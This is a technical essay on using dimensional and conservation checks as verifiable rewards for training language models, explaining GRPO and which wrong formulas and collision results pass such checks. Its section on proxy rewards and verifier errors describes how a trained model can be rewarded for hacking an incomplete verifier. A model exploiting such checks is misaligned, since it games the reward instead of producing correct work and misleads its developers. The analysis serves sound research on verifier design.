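# Dimensional analysis and conservation checks as rewards for scientific and mathematical reasoning

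## Physical checks and training rewards: the background

Dimensional analysis checks whether the two sides of a physics formula measure the same kind of quantity. The test is old, quick and useful, but a wrong formula can pass it. A ball that falls from rest through a height h, with no air resistance, lands at a speed of √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula √(gh) also gives a speed in metres per second, but for a drop of 20 metres it gives 14 m/s instead of the correct value of about 19.8 m/s. *Dimensional Analysis*, a Durham University teaching page, derives the form of this law from dimensions alone as C√(sa), where s is distance and a is acceleration, but the method cannot determine the constant C.

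Checking units this way does a student little harm, because the student still wants the right answer and will keep looking for it. But if a developer trains a language model by rewarding every response whose units agree, training makes √(gh) more likely for the same reason as √(2gh). Researchers have tried rewarding both unit agreement and the conservation of quantities such as energy and momentum. Whether these rewards help depends on which errors the checks miss and what else the developer rewards.

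### Units, dimensions and conserved quantities

A unit is a reference amount of some quantity, and a measurement is a number multiplied by a unit. The same speed can therefore have different numbers in different units. NIST's *SP 330*, the United States text of the official description of the SI units, gives the example of 25 m/s, which equals 90 km/h.

A quantity's dimension is the kind of quantity it is, written as a product of powers of base quantities. Speed has the dimension L/T, length divided by time, whatever its units. Force has the dimension ML/T² because it is mass times acceleration. The SI has seven base quantities: time, length, mass, electric current, temperature, amount of substance and luminous intensity. A quantity is dimensionless when all the powers are zero, as with the refractive index of glass, which is a ratio of two speeds.

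Redish (2020), in *Using math in physics*, explains that dimensions matter more than numbers because a law of physics cannot depend on the choice of units. The equation 1 inch = 2.54 cm is legitimate although the numbers differ, because both sides are the same length. The equation x = t is not legitimate, even when x is 3 cm and t is 3 seconds, because the numbers no longer match when the units change. In inches and minutes, x is 1.18 and t is 0.05.

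An equation is dimensionally homogeneous if its two sides have the same dimension and any terms it adds together also share a dimension. *Dimensional Analysis*, a textbook chapter from the University of Central Florida, adds that the arguments of functions such as sines, logarithms and exponentials must be dimensionless. The equation s = vt + ½at² is homogeneous because each of its three terms is a length. If a student swaps the powers of t and writes s = vt² + ½at, the terms have three different dimensions: L, LT and L/T. A dimensional check tests for homogeneity, so it accepts the first equation and rejects the second.

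A conserved quantity is one whose total stays constant in time, such as the momentum of two carts that collide on a frictionless track. The total stays constant only under certain conditions. For momentum, University of Central Florida's *Linear Momentum and Collisions* lists two: the mass of the system does not change, and the net force from outside is zero. OpenStax calls a system that meets both conditions closed, or isolated. (In thermodynamics a "closed" system may still exchange energy with its surroundings, so a check on energy has to count heat and work as well.)

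A conservation check tests whether the total of a conserved quantity, such as momentum, is the same before and after an event. Suppose a 1 kg cart moving at 3 m/s runs into a 2 kg cart at rest and sticks to it. The total momentum is 3 kg·m/s before the collision, so the joined carts must move at 1 m/s. An answer of 1.5 m/s would give a total of 4.5 kg·m/s, so it fails the check.

A momentum check fails for the falling ball because the ball alone is not a closed system. Gravity acts on it from outside, and its momentum grows from zero as it falls. A program that required the ball's momentum to stay constant would reject every correct solution. An energy check works well, however. The ball loses potential energy of mgh and should gain the same amount of kinetic energy, ½mv². Substituting v = √(gh) gives only ½mgh, half the expected amount, so the energy check rejects this formula even though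 it passes the dimensional check.

### What passing and failing establish

A correct formula must be dimensionally homogeneous, but homogeneity is not sufficient for correctness because incorrect formulas can be homogeneous too. Conservation is also necessary but not sufficient, since many incorrect accounts of a closed system still keep the total of the conserved quantity constant.

A dimensional check can show that an equation is wrong, but not that it is right. An equation that fails the check, in the words of the University of Central Florida chapter, "cannot possibly be" a correct statement of physical law. In the chapter's example, a person trying to recall the area of a circle who half remembers both πr² and 2πr can rule out 2πr, because it is a length. But if the person has combined the two into 2πr², the check will not catch the mistake, because 2πr² also has the dimensions of an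 area. Durham University notes that the check likewise cannot confirm the ½ in s = ut + ½at².

How strongly a pass suggests that an answer is correct depends on how many wrong answers also pass. Suppose a model is right half the time and a check never rejects a correct answer. If the check accepts 80 per cent of wrong answers, a response that passes has a 56 per cent chance of being correct, hardly better than before. If it accepts only 10 per cent of them, the chance is 91 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why calling a check "necessary, not sufficient" is only the start of an assessment, since such a check would still be a very good test if almost no wrong answers passed it.

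A failed check proves an error only if the check is sound, and programmed checks often have faults. Kurban, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning*, built automatic checks for claims about materials, such as whether a claimed peak in an X-ray pattern lies where Bragg's law allows one. Human reviewers confirmed 77.2 per cent of the flagged X-ray claims as real violations, and between 88.6 and 95.3 per cent in the five other families of check. Most of the mistaken X-ray flags occurred because the model's peak was just outside the permitted tolerance of half a degree. Another check tested whether a computed magnetisation was exactly zero, and it misfired on 82 of 3,000 materials whose value was only very close to zero. These mistakes came from the program's thresholds, not the underlying physics, and a conservation check that compares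 rounded decimals needs a threshold too.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and is adjusted to make higher-reward responses more likely. Earlier methods for language models took the reward from a second model that had learned human preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces that second model with a verifier, an automatic test of the response whose result is the reward. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the method's name to the training recipe for the language model Tülu 3 and its popularity to DeepSeek-R1. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), DeepSeek rewarded R1 for reaching correct answers and did not train it to follow human-selected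 reasoning examples.

One round of training goes as follows.

1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the standard procedure, used 64 per question; Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, a study of physics olympiad problems, used 16.
2. The verifier scores each response, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The procedure compares each score with the rest of the group and computes an advantage.
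4. An update to the model raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

The comparison in the third step is the group-normalised advantage. For response i with reward rᵢ it is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where r̄ is the mean reward of the group, σ is its standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. *DeepSeekMath* called the whole procedure group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Its main saving was to take the group mean as the baseline, where the previous method needed a separate model, about as large as the one in training, to predict the reward. The procedure also limits the size of each update and penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.

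Two properties of the formula matter for physical checks. First, if every response in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Second, because the formula divides by the standard deviation, a verifier that gives 0.1 for a pass affects training about as much as one that gives 1, provided the rewards don't differ for any other reason. In variants that omit the division, the size of the reward still matters.

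For example, suppose the model gives four responses for the falling ball's landing speed. The table shows their advantages under a dimensional check and under an answer reward, which a response receives when its final answer matches a known reference.

| Response | Dimension | Dimensional check: reward | Advantage | Answer reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(2gh), correct | L/T | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.73 |
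| √(gh) | L/T | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| gh | L²/T² | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| √(2h/g) | T | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |

The dimensional check gives the wrong speed the same advantage as the right one. On a harder problem, all four responses might be wrong. If only one had the right dimension, it would get an advantage of +1.73, the same advantage that the answer reward gives the correct solution in the table. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including errors.

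### Proxy rewards and verifier errors

A proxy reward is the quantity that training raises, while the true reward is what the developer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change in behaviour raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning both other rooms scores 0, although the owner would much prefer the latter. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it is not hackable. Whether an incomplete proxy is hackable therefore depends on what it omits.

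A dimensional check used alone is hackable by this definition. For example, one model might correctly answer √(2gh) in 60 per cent of its attempts and give an answer with the wrong dimension in the rest, while another always answers √(gh), which has the right dimension but is wrong. The check would give the first model an average reward of 0.6 and the second 1.0.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) divide the responses that a verifier passes into correct responses and accepted errors, which are wrong responses that pass. They point out that the training objective is the probability of a pass, so it counts both groups alike. Their analysis assumes that the verifier accepts every correct response. This suits an ideal physical check, since a necessary condition should never exclude a right answer.

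The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong responses that the verifier passes. It differs from what Moya and colleagues call the hacked share, which is the share of passing responses that are wrong. If a model writes 60 correct responses that all pass and 40 wrong ones, 10 of which pass, the false acceptance rate is 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent, and the hacked share is 10 out of 70, or about 14 per cent. Both can change during training even if the verifier stays the same, because the model's responses change. A rate measured on a fixed set of old responses may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate after a thousand updates.

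A false rejection occurs when a verifier marks a correct response as wrong. A physicist who sets the speed of light equal to 1 may correctly write E = m, and a dimensional check that expects SI dimensions will reject it. Verifiers that compare answers with a reference often make this mistake because equal answers can be written differently, such as "1/2" and "0.5". In the studies that Gupta and Joshi collect, rule-based checkers for mathematics were almost always right when they accepted an answer, but they accepted only 86 to 93 per cent of correct answers on average. On general science questions, the figure fell to between 35 and 58 per cent.

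### Why developers want to use physical checks

Physical checks are attractive partly because they need no reference answers. Trusted reference answers are scarce in science, where answers come in many forms. A program can test whether a formula for a speed has the dimension L/T without knowing the correct formula, so a developer could in principle train on problems that nobody has solved. Kurban and colleagues make the same case for materials data, where the checks need no human labels and the supply of test cases grows with the public databases. However, they note that verifiers for mathematics and code are close to exact, whereas their own physical checks are necessary conditions that sometimes give wrong results.

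Another reason to use these checks is that they take little computation. Once a program has parsed the formula and has the dimension of each symbol, a dimensional check is only arithmetic on a few exponents. A conservation check computes two totals and compares them. Neither needs a human grader or a second language model, which matters when there are 16 or 64 responses to score for each prompt.

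Physical checks also apply to single steps. An answer reward gives one number for the whole solution and does not show where it failed, but a program can test the dimensions of each line of a derivation. *DeepSeekMath* already describes a version of its procedure for step-by-step rewards. In this version, each step gets a score, the procedure normalises the scores across the group, and each word or symbol receives the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. Step checks can also expose a bad argument behind an acceptable answer. Kurban and colleagues give the case of a model that reads a scale bar of 100 nanometres in an image and then reports a feature of 10 micrometres, a mistake that is visible in the reasoning whatever the final answer is.

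*CMPhysBench* (2025), a benchmark for condensed matter physics, recommends testing units, conservation laws and limiting cases while a model writes its answer. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) supplements an answer reward with separate rewards for the choice of governing law and for consistent execution. Yang tested the most direct version of the idea, which adds shaping terms (smaller rewards or penalties for other properties of the response) to the answer reward. These terms covered answer format, dimensional consistency, well-formed symbols and violations of conservation laws. The plain answer reward did better on three of four open-ended benchmarks and tied on the fourth, although Yang remarks that a denser reward "looks free" because physics solutions already expose all these signals.

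## How a dimensional check works and which wrong formulas pass it

To check a formula's dimensions, a program starts with the individual symbols and works up to a dimension for each side of the equation.

### The algorithm

1. Parse the formula into a tree, with symbols and numbers at the tips and operations such as multiplication at the branches.
2. Give each symbol a vector of exponents, one for each base quantity. In the order mass, length, time, a force is (1, 1, −2) and a plain number is (0, 0, 0).
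3. Work up the tree, computing a vector for each operation by the rules in the table. If an operation breaks a rule, the formula fails.
4. Compare the vectors for the two sides. If they are equal, the formula passes.

| Operation | Rule for the exponent vectors |
|---|---|
| Product ab | Add them |
| Quotient a/b | Subtract the second from the first |
| Power aⁿ | Multiply by n |
| Sum or difference a ± b | They must be equal, and the result has the same vector |
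| Sine, logarithm or exponential | The argument must have the zero vector, and so does the result |
| Derivative da/db | Subtract the second from the first |
| Integral of a over b | Add them |

For example, a mass m on a spring with light friction has the position x = A e^(−bt/2m) cos(ωt), where A is a length, b is a friction coefficient in kilograms per second, and ω is a frequency. To check bt/2m, the program adds the vectors for b, (1, 0, −1), and t, (0, 0, 1), then subtracts the vector for m, (1, 0, 0). The result is (0, 0, 0), so the exponent is dimensionless, as it must be. The product ωt is also dimensionless. The right-hand side therefore has the dimension of A, which is a length like x, and the formula passes.

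If a student leaves the m out of the damping factor e^(−bt/2m) and writes e^(−bt/2), the exponent has the dimension of mass and the formula fails the check. If the student leaves out the 2 and writes e^(−bt/m), the formula passes, although the oscillation dies away at twice the correct rate. In general, the check catches wrong powers, missing factors that have a dimension, and inverted ratios of quantities with different dimensions.

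The rules also reject some correct formulas. When a gas expands at constant temperature from volume V₁ to V₂, its entropy rises by nR ln(V₂/V₁). A student may split the logarithm and write nR ln V₂ − nR ln V₁, which gives the same number in any units, but a strict program rejects it because it takes the logarithm of a volume, which is not dimensionless. The program must also let a literal zero match any dimension, or it would reject valid equations such as x = 0, where x is a length.

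### Machine-checked versions in Lean

*Formalizing Dimensional Analysis Using the Lean Theorem Prover* (Bobbin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) expresses these rules in Lean, a proof assistant in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. The paper defines a dimension as a function that assigns an exponent to each base quantity. It makes the dimension part of a variable's type, which is Lean's label for what kind of object something is. Lean then rejects adding a length to a time as a type mismatch, just as it rejects adding a number to a sentence.

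In this system, even F = ma first produced an error because Lean did not automatically treat force and mass times acceleration as the same dimension. Bobbin and colleagues added a conversion that requires a proof that the two dimensions match, and a routine that found this proof in every case they tried.

As a demonstration they used the Lennard-Jones potential, a formula for the energy of two molecules a distance r apart:

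V = 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶]

where ε is an energy and σ is a length. Since σ/r is dimensionless, the dimensions would still match with other powers in place of 12 and 6, or with a plus sign in the middle. Bobbin and colleagues also proved that the energy is zero at r = σ. That theorem would be false with the plus sign, but it would still hold if the powers were 9 and 6.

*The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) explains that Lean checks only that a proof's conclusion follows from the hypotheses the user supplies. The declared dimensions are among those hypotheses, and they can be wrong. Bobbin and colleagues list Boltzmann's constant k in kg·m²/(s²·K) in their table of SI definitions, but their code declares it without the mass. Lean can't detect the error because the value and the declared dimension both omit the mass. With this k, a check would reject the correct formula for the typical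 speed of a gas molecule, √(3kT/m), and accept √(3kT), which leaves out the molecule's mass.

A physical law can also be a hypothesis. *Lean4Physics* (2025) provides a library of units and 200 textbook and competition problems stated in Lean. In one problem, an object's position is 3t² − 2t in metres, with t in seconds, and the task is to prove that its acceleration is 6 m/s². The problem statement supplies the law x = v₀t + ½at². If the ½ were missing, every dimension would still match, and Lean would accept a proof that the acceleration is 3 m/s².

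### The check as a set of linear equations

For a formula that is a single product of powers, the check reduces to linear algebra. Suppose a response proposes

y = C · x₁^(a₁) · x₂^(a₂) ⋯ xₙ^(aₙ)

where C is a plain number. Write the exponent vectors of x₁ to xₙ as the columns of a matrix D, and let d be the exponent vector of y. The formula passes exactly when

D·a = d

where a is the list of powers. This gives one equation for each base quantity.

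The equations for the exponents may have no solution. *AI Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2021), which describes a system that searches data for formulas and tests them against known theory, gives the example of the gravitational force between two masses m₁ and m₂ a distance r apart. If the formula can contain only m₁, m₂, r and plain numbers, no product of powers passes the check, because the units of force include time and none of these quantities has time in its units.

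Adding the gravitational constant G, with dimension L³/(MT²), makes a solution possible. If the powers of m₁, m₂, r and G are a₁ to a₄, the equations are:

- mass: a₁ + a₂ − a₄ = 1
- length: a₃ + 3a₄ = 1
- time: −2a₄ = −2

The third equation gives a₄ = 1, and the second then gives a₃ = −2. The first gives only a₁ + a₂ = 2. Newton's law, Gm₁m₂/r², satisfies this, but so do Gm₁²/r² and Gm₁³/(m₂r²). These formulas differ from Newton's law only by a power of m₁/m₂, which is dimensionless.

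In general, if a and a′ are both solutions, then D·(a − a′) = 0, so their difference gives the powers in a dimensionless group. The number of independent groups is n − rank(D), where the rank is the number of linearly independent columns of D. If any solution exists, the solutions therefore have n − rank(D) free exponents. In the gravity example this is 4 − 3 = 1. For the speed of a falling ball, the only inputs are h and g and the rank is 2, so no exponent is free and the only product of powers that passes is C√(gh).

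The check is strictest when a problem has few quantities and their dimensions all differ. Each additional mass or length in the problem gives wrong formulas another way to pass.

A classroom exercise can make the check look stronger than it is. Redish asks students for the height to which a liquid rises in a narrow tube, given the form γ/(ρgdⁿ), where γ is the surface tension, ρ is the density and d is the tube's diameter. Dimensions require n = 1, but the exercise has already fixed the other three powers on grounds of physical plausibility. If all four were free, √(γ/(ρg)) would also pass, which wrongly predicts that the liquid rises equally high in wide and narrow tubes.

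### The Buckingham pi theorem and the pendulum

The Buckingham pi theorem also covers the many formulas that are not single products of powers because they contain sums, sines or exponentials. According to MathWorld's *Buckingham Pi Theorem*, if the dimensions of n quantities have rank r, any homogeneous equation linking them can be rewritten using only n − r independent dimensionless groups. (This n includes the quantity on the left-hand side, so it is one larger than the n of the previous section.) Bobbin and colleagues implemented the theorem in Lean, and *Types, equations, dimensions and the Pi theorem* (Botta and Jansson, 2023) formalised it in Idris, another programming language.

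For a dimensional check, the consequence is that every formula for y that passes has the form

y = y₀ · Φ(Π₁, …, Πₚ)

where y₀ is one product of powers with the right dimension, Π₁ to Πₚ are the independent dimensionless groups of the inputs, and Φ is a function. The check determines y₀ but places no restriction on Φ. If the inputs form no dimensionless group, Φ is just a number, as with the falling ball. If they form one or more, Φ may be any function of them at all.

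The pendulum is the standard example. Its period T could depend on the length l, the gravitational acceleration g, the mass m of the bob, and the largest angle θ of the swing. The angle is the only dimensionless group, so

T = C·√(l/g)·f(θ)

A change of units shows why. Take the pendulum's length as the unit of length, its mass as the unit of mass, and √(l/g) as the unit of time. Then l, m and g all equal 1, and the period is a number that can depend only on θ. Converting back to seconds multiplies this number by √(l/g).

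The check does establish two substantial facts here: the period does not depend on the mass, and it grows as the square root of the length. But it accepts every number C and every function f. For moderate swings, with θ in radians, the correct period is approximately

T = 2π√(l/g)·(1 + θ²/16)

A response with θ²/8 in place of θ²/16 also passes the dimensional check. The table gives the periods from several formulas for a one-metre pendulum swinging out to 60 degrees. The true period is 2.15 seconds.

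| Formula for the period | Prediction | Dimensional check |
|---|---|---|
| 2π√(l/g)·(1 + θ²/16) | 2.14 s | Pass |
| 2π√(l/g)·(1 + θ²/8) | 2.28 s | Pass |
| 2π√(l/g)·(1 − θ²/16) | 1.87 s | Pass |
| π√(l/g) | 1.00 s | Pass |
| 2π√(l/g)·e^θ | 5.72 s | Pass |
| 2π√(g/l) | none, since this is a frequency | Fail |

The fifth formula is absurd because it makes the period grow with the angle even for the smallest swings. The second is a more realistic mistake, because it is easy to lose a factor of two when expanding the equations by hand. At a swing of 10 degrees it differs from the correct formula by only 0.2 per cent, so a numerical comparison with a tolerance of 1 per cent would miss it too.

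### The errors that survive

The formulas that pass despite being wrong fall into six main classes.

| Error | Correct formula | Wrong formula that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical factor | Moment of inertia of a solid sphere: ⅖mr² | ⅔mr² |
| Sign | Speed at height h of a ball thrown upwards at speed u: √(u² − 2gh) | √(u² + 2gh) |
| Swapped quantities of the same dimension | Force that balances a lever: F₁d₁/d₂ | F₁d₂/d₁ |
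| Dropped term | Pressure at depth h in a lake: p₀ + ρgh | ρgh |
| Wrong function of a ratio | Slowing of a moving clock: 1/√(1 − v²/c²) | 1/(1 − v²/c²) |
| Different kind of quantity with the same dimension | Work done by a torque τ through an angle φ: τφ | τ |

Some of these errors are large. If a force of 100 newtons acts two metres from a lever's pivot and the other arm is half a metre long, the balancing force is 400 newtons, but the formula with the arm lengths swapped gives 25. Leaving out the atmospheric pressure p₀ roughly halves the calculated pressure ten metres down in a lake.

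Many of the wrong formulas that pass are also plausible. The wrong moment of inertia in the table is correct for a thin hollow sphere, so a model could retrieve it from a textbook and apply it to the wrong object. The formula ρgh is correct for the pressure above atmospheric pressure. A dimensional check cannot detect that a correct formula is for a different quantity or object if the two answers have the same dimension.

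The pi theorem explains why most of the wrong formulas in the table pass the check. For example, the pressure at depth h is p₀(1 + x), where x is the dimensionless group ρgh/p₀. Omitting the surface pressure leaves p₀x, which also passes because it is still p₀ times a function of x.

An exponent vector does not record everything about a quantity, so a dimensional check can also pass an answer that confuses two quantities with the same dimension. Torque and energy, for example, both have the dimension ML²/T². If a mechanic applies a torque of 20 newton-metres through a quarter turn, the work done is about 31 joules, but the wrong answer "20 joules" also passes the check. Heat capacity and entropy share a dimension too. The check also can't distinguish a temperature in degrees Celsius from an absolute temperature, so it accepts T = 20 in the gas law pV = nRT when the correct value is T = 293,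 and the resulting pressure is badly wrong.

If the response is a number and not a formula, the check can test only its unit, so 14 m/s and 9,000 m/s both pass when the question asks for a speed. Some reward code only recognises the name of a unit.

A developer can separate some of these quantities by adding base dimensions. Redish argues that angles should have their own dimension, since people can choose to measure them in degrees or radians, but concedes that this is controversial. Torque would then be energy per angle, and the check would reject τ as an amount of work. It would also reject the usual arc length formula, s = rθ, unless the writer added a constant to cancel the angle. The correct pendulum formula would fail too, because it adds θ² to a plain number.

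Another scheme, due to Huntley, treats lengths in different directions as different dimensions. A cannonball with horizontal speed v_x and vertical speed v_y has range 2v_xv_y/g. The ordinary check ignores the factor of 2 and also accepts v_x²/g and v_y²/g. With directed lengths, only v_xv_y/g has the right dimension. But the scheme would also reject the ordinary formula for the ball's total speed, √(v_x² + v_y²), because it adds the squares of lengths in different directions. Both schemes catch more errors than the ordinary check but reject correct formulas that physicists use routinely.

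### Constants that carry units

The check works only if the program has the dimension of every symbol. Many correct laws contain a constant whose units make the two sides match, such as G in Newton's law of gravitation or the stiffness of a spring. If a response can introduce such constants freely, almost any formula can pass.

Cornelio and colleagues met this problem in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. They note that if every term can have a constant with units of its own, dimensional analysis "conveys essentially no information". One of their examples is a nonsensical formula for the gravitational force:

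F = h₂m₁/m₂ + h₃m₂r

This passes if h₂ is a force and h₃ has the dimension 1/T². A suitable pair of constants exists for any two terms.

AI Feynman, another program for finding formulas in data, avoids the problem by forbidding fitted constants with units. The user supplies the values and units of universal constants such as G. Austel, Cornelio and colleagues (2020) point out in *Symbolic Regression using Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Optimization* that AI Feynman therefore cannot discover the value of G from data, whereas their own program can. In their main experiment, they allowed constants with units but at most one constant per formula, which preserves part of the check. With only h₂ available, the formula above still fails because no constant corrects the dimension of m₂r.

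A formula that omits a variable can also pass a dimensional check if its constants are allowed to carry units. For the planets of the solar system, Cornelio and colleagues' program produced a period of √(0.1319d³), where d is the distance between the planet and the sun. The formula fits the eight planets to within 1 per cent. The correct law has 4π² divided by the product of G and the combined mass of the sun and the planet in place of 0.1319. That mass is nearly the same for every planet because the sun is so heavy. A second test, which varied one quantity at a time, showed that the formula fails for larger masses.

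A developer who scores a language model's responses faces the same choice. If the check accepts any symbol that the model defines, including "a constant k with appropriate units", almost every formula can pass. The developer can instead allow only a fixed list of constants, but the list has to be short. The speed of light c, Planck's constant ħ and the gravitational constant G have independent dimensions, so a suitable product of their powers can correct any mismatch in mass, length and time. For the falling ball, gh fails as a speed, but gh/c passes, even though it gives less than a millionth of a metre per second for a drop of 20 metres. A separate list for each problem avoids this, but someone has to compile the lists.

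### Natural units

Physicists who work on particles and relativity usually choose units in which c and ħ both equal 1. As Redish notes, dimensions are partly a matter of choice, and setting c to 1 gives space and time the same dimension. This simplifies calculations but weakens the dimensional check.

The speed of light c is a length divided by a time, so setting it to 1 makes L equal to T. The constant ħ has the dimension ML²/T, so setting it to 1 as well makes M equal to 1/L. Every length or time then has the dimension of an inverse mass, and the dimension MᵃLᵇTᵈ reduces to M raised to the power a − b − d. This exponent is 1 for energy, momentum, mass and acceleration, and 0 for speed.

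The force that keeps a mass m moving at speed v in a circle of radius r shows how much information the check loses in natural units. In SI units the three inputs have independent dimensions, so mv²/r is the only product of powers that passes, up to a numerical factor. In natural units a force has the exponent 2, m and 1/r each have the exponent 1, and v has the exponent 0. The formula mv²/r still passes, but so do m², v/r² and m²v⁵. The rank of D has fallen from three to one, so two of the three powers in the product are free, compared with none in SI units.

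A program cannot recover the lost information by putting c and ħ back. The wrong kinetic energy formula ½mv³ fails in SI units but passes in natural units, where speed is dimensionless. Restoring the constants would turn it into ½mv³/c, which passes in SI units too. For a one-tonne car at 30 m/s, this gives less than a tenth of a joule, while the correct energy is 450,000 joules. In effect, natural units let any formula include factors of c and ħ, whether or not the problem calls for them. If a physicist also sets G to 1, as is common in work on quantum gravity, mass, length and time all become dimensionless and the check accepts every mechanical formula.

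The result of a dimensional check depends on which system of units a response uses. The Lean library *lean units* (ecyrbe, 2025) defines natural units separately from SI units, but a language model's response often doesn't state which system it uses. If the program assumes SI units, it rejects formulas such as E = m, which is correct in natural units. If it assumes natural units, it accepts the wrong formula ½mv³ for kinetic energy.

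## How conservation checks work and which wrong results pass them

A conservation check can catch numerical errors that a dimensional check misses, such as the missing √2 in √(gh) for the falling ball's speed. But a wrong result can still pass, because many different outcomes can have the same total.

### The procedure

1. Choose the system, meaning the bodies or substances whose contributions count.
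2. Choose two moments to compare, usually just before and just after an event.
3. Add up the conserved quantity at each moment.
4. Accept the result if the two totals differ by no more than a chosen tolerance.

People who write simulations test their code with conservation checks. *Granular physics in low-gravity environments using DEM* (2011) simulated a Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball strikes a row of hanging balls. With perfectly elastic balls, the total momentum after the collision matched its starting value to better than one part in 10¹², and the kinetic energy matched to one part in 10¹¹. The momentum matched just as closely with balls that lose energy as they deform, so the momentum check could not show which kind of ball was in the simulation.

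### A collision in one dimension

Suppose a 2 kg cart moving at 3 m/s hits a 1 kg cart at rest. The collision is elastic, which means that the total kinetic energy is the same afterwards. If the final velocities are v₁′ and v₂′, conservation of momentum requires

2v₁′ + v₂′ = 6

This equation has infinitely many solutions. Conservation of kinetic energy adds a second equation:

v₁′² + ½v₂′² = 9

Substituting v₂′ = 6 − 2v₁′ gives v₁′² − 4v₁′ + 3 = 0, so v₁′ is either 1 or 3. In the correct solution, the heavy cart slows to 1 m/s and the light cart moves off at 4 m/s. In the other, the heavy cart continues at 3 m/s and the light cart stays at rest, as if they had never collided.

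| Final velocities (m/s) | Momentum (kg·m/s) | Kinetic energy (J) | Momentum check | Energy check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 (correct) | 6 | 9 | Pass | Pass |
| 3 and 0 | 6 | 9 | Pass | Pass |
| 2 and 2 | 6 | 6 | Pass | Fail |
| 0 and 6 | 6 | 18 | Pass | Fail |
| 1 and −4 | −2 | 9 | Fail | Pass |

Here the two checks together leave only one wrong answer, which is a copy of the starting state. No further conservation law would exclude it, because copying the starting state leaves the total of every quantity unchanged. Excluding it requires a different kind of fact. One cart can't pass through the other, so v₂′ must be at least as large as v₁′.

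The program also has to take the masses from the problem, not from the response. If a model misreads the heavy cart's mass as 3 kg and solves the collision correctly from there, it gets 1.5 and 4.5 m/s. These velocities conserve momentum and energy exactly for a 3 kg cart, so the program catches the error only if it uses the correct mass, which gives a final momentum of 7.5 kg·m/s instead of 6.

### More directions and more bodies

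In two dimensions each final velocity has two components, so a collision of two bodies has four unknowns. Momentum supplies two equations and energy one. As LibreTexts' *Two Dimensional Elastic Collisions* points out, this leaves one quantity that the conservation laws do not determine. In three dimensions there are six unknowns and four equations, which leaves two. In general, an elastic collision of n bodies in d dimensions has nd unknowns and d + 1 equations, so the number of free parameters is

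nd − d − 1

| | One dimension | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bodies | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Three bodies | 1 | 3 | 5 |

If the collision is not elastic, the energy equation no longer applies and each number in the table rises by one.

In an example from LibreTexts, a ball moving at 3 m/s hits an identical ball at rest and leaves at 30 degrees to its original path. Its speed is now 2.6 m/s, and the other ball moves off at 1.5 m/s, 60 degrees to the other side. The question has to include the 30-degree angle because the conservation laws do not determine it. If the first ball leaves at 45 degrees instead, both balls move at 2.1 m/s, and momentum and energy are still conserved.

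Some questions supply the missing information through geometry. UNSW's *Collisions in two dimensions* explains that the force between smooth balls acts along the line joining their centres. A question that gives the offset between the centres therefore has a single correct answer, but a conservation check that ignores the offset accepts a range of angles. It also accepts the answer in which the balls' velocities don't change, which the University of Central Florida textbook lists as "no collision", one of three ways to satisfy the equations for equal masses.

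Extra bodies have a similar effect even in one dimension. *Magic mass ratios of complete energy-momentum transfer in one-dimensional elastic three-body collisions* (2013) uses Newton's cradle to illustrate that momentum and energy alone do not determine the final velocities. Suppose a 1 kg ball moving at 3 m/s strikes two identical stationary balls in a row. In the familiar outcome, the last ball leaves at 3 m/s and the others stop. But momentum and energy are also conserved if the first ball rebounds at 1 m/s and the other two move forward at 2 m/s each. The momentum is −1 + 2 + 2 = 3 kg·m/s, and the squares of the speeds add up to 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, the same as before.

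A test of where the momentum goes can distinguish these outcomes. *GAUGE* (2026), a benchmark for simulators and AI-generated video, applies such a test to videos of a Newton's cradle. It measures the height h_L from which the first ball falls and the height h_R that the last ball reaches, then computes √(h_R/h_L), the share of the momentum that the last ball received. An ideal cradle scores 1, while the outcome with the rebound would score 0.67. The videos showed a recognisable cradle but often failed the test and varied widely from one collision to the next.

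### Fields in which nothing happens

Many laws of physics are differential equations, which relate the rates at which a quantity changes in space and time. A program can test a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation and moving every term to one side. The result, called the residual, is zero wherever the solution satisfies the equation.

The convection equation, which describes a pattern u carried along at a constant speed, is a common test case:

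∂u/∂t + 50 ∂u/∂x = 0

If the pattern starts as sin x, the correct solution is sin(x − 50t), a wave that moves to the right without changing shape. But u = 0 also has a residual of zero everywhere, as *ProPINN* (2025) notes, and so does any other function of x − 50t. Only the initial condition rules these out. Comparing totals would not rule out u = 0, because sin x also adds up to zero over a full wavelength.

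Other equations have the same problem. According to *Learning in Sinusoidal Spaces with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2021), a constant field satisfies the heat equation, the wave equation, Laplace's equation and, when there is no external source, the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A response that proposes still water therefore passes the residual check for any flow without an external source if the program ignores the initial and boundary conditions.

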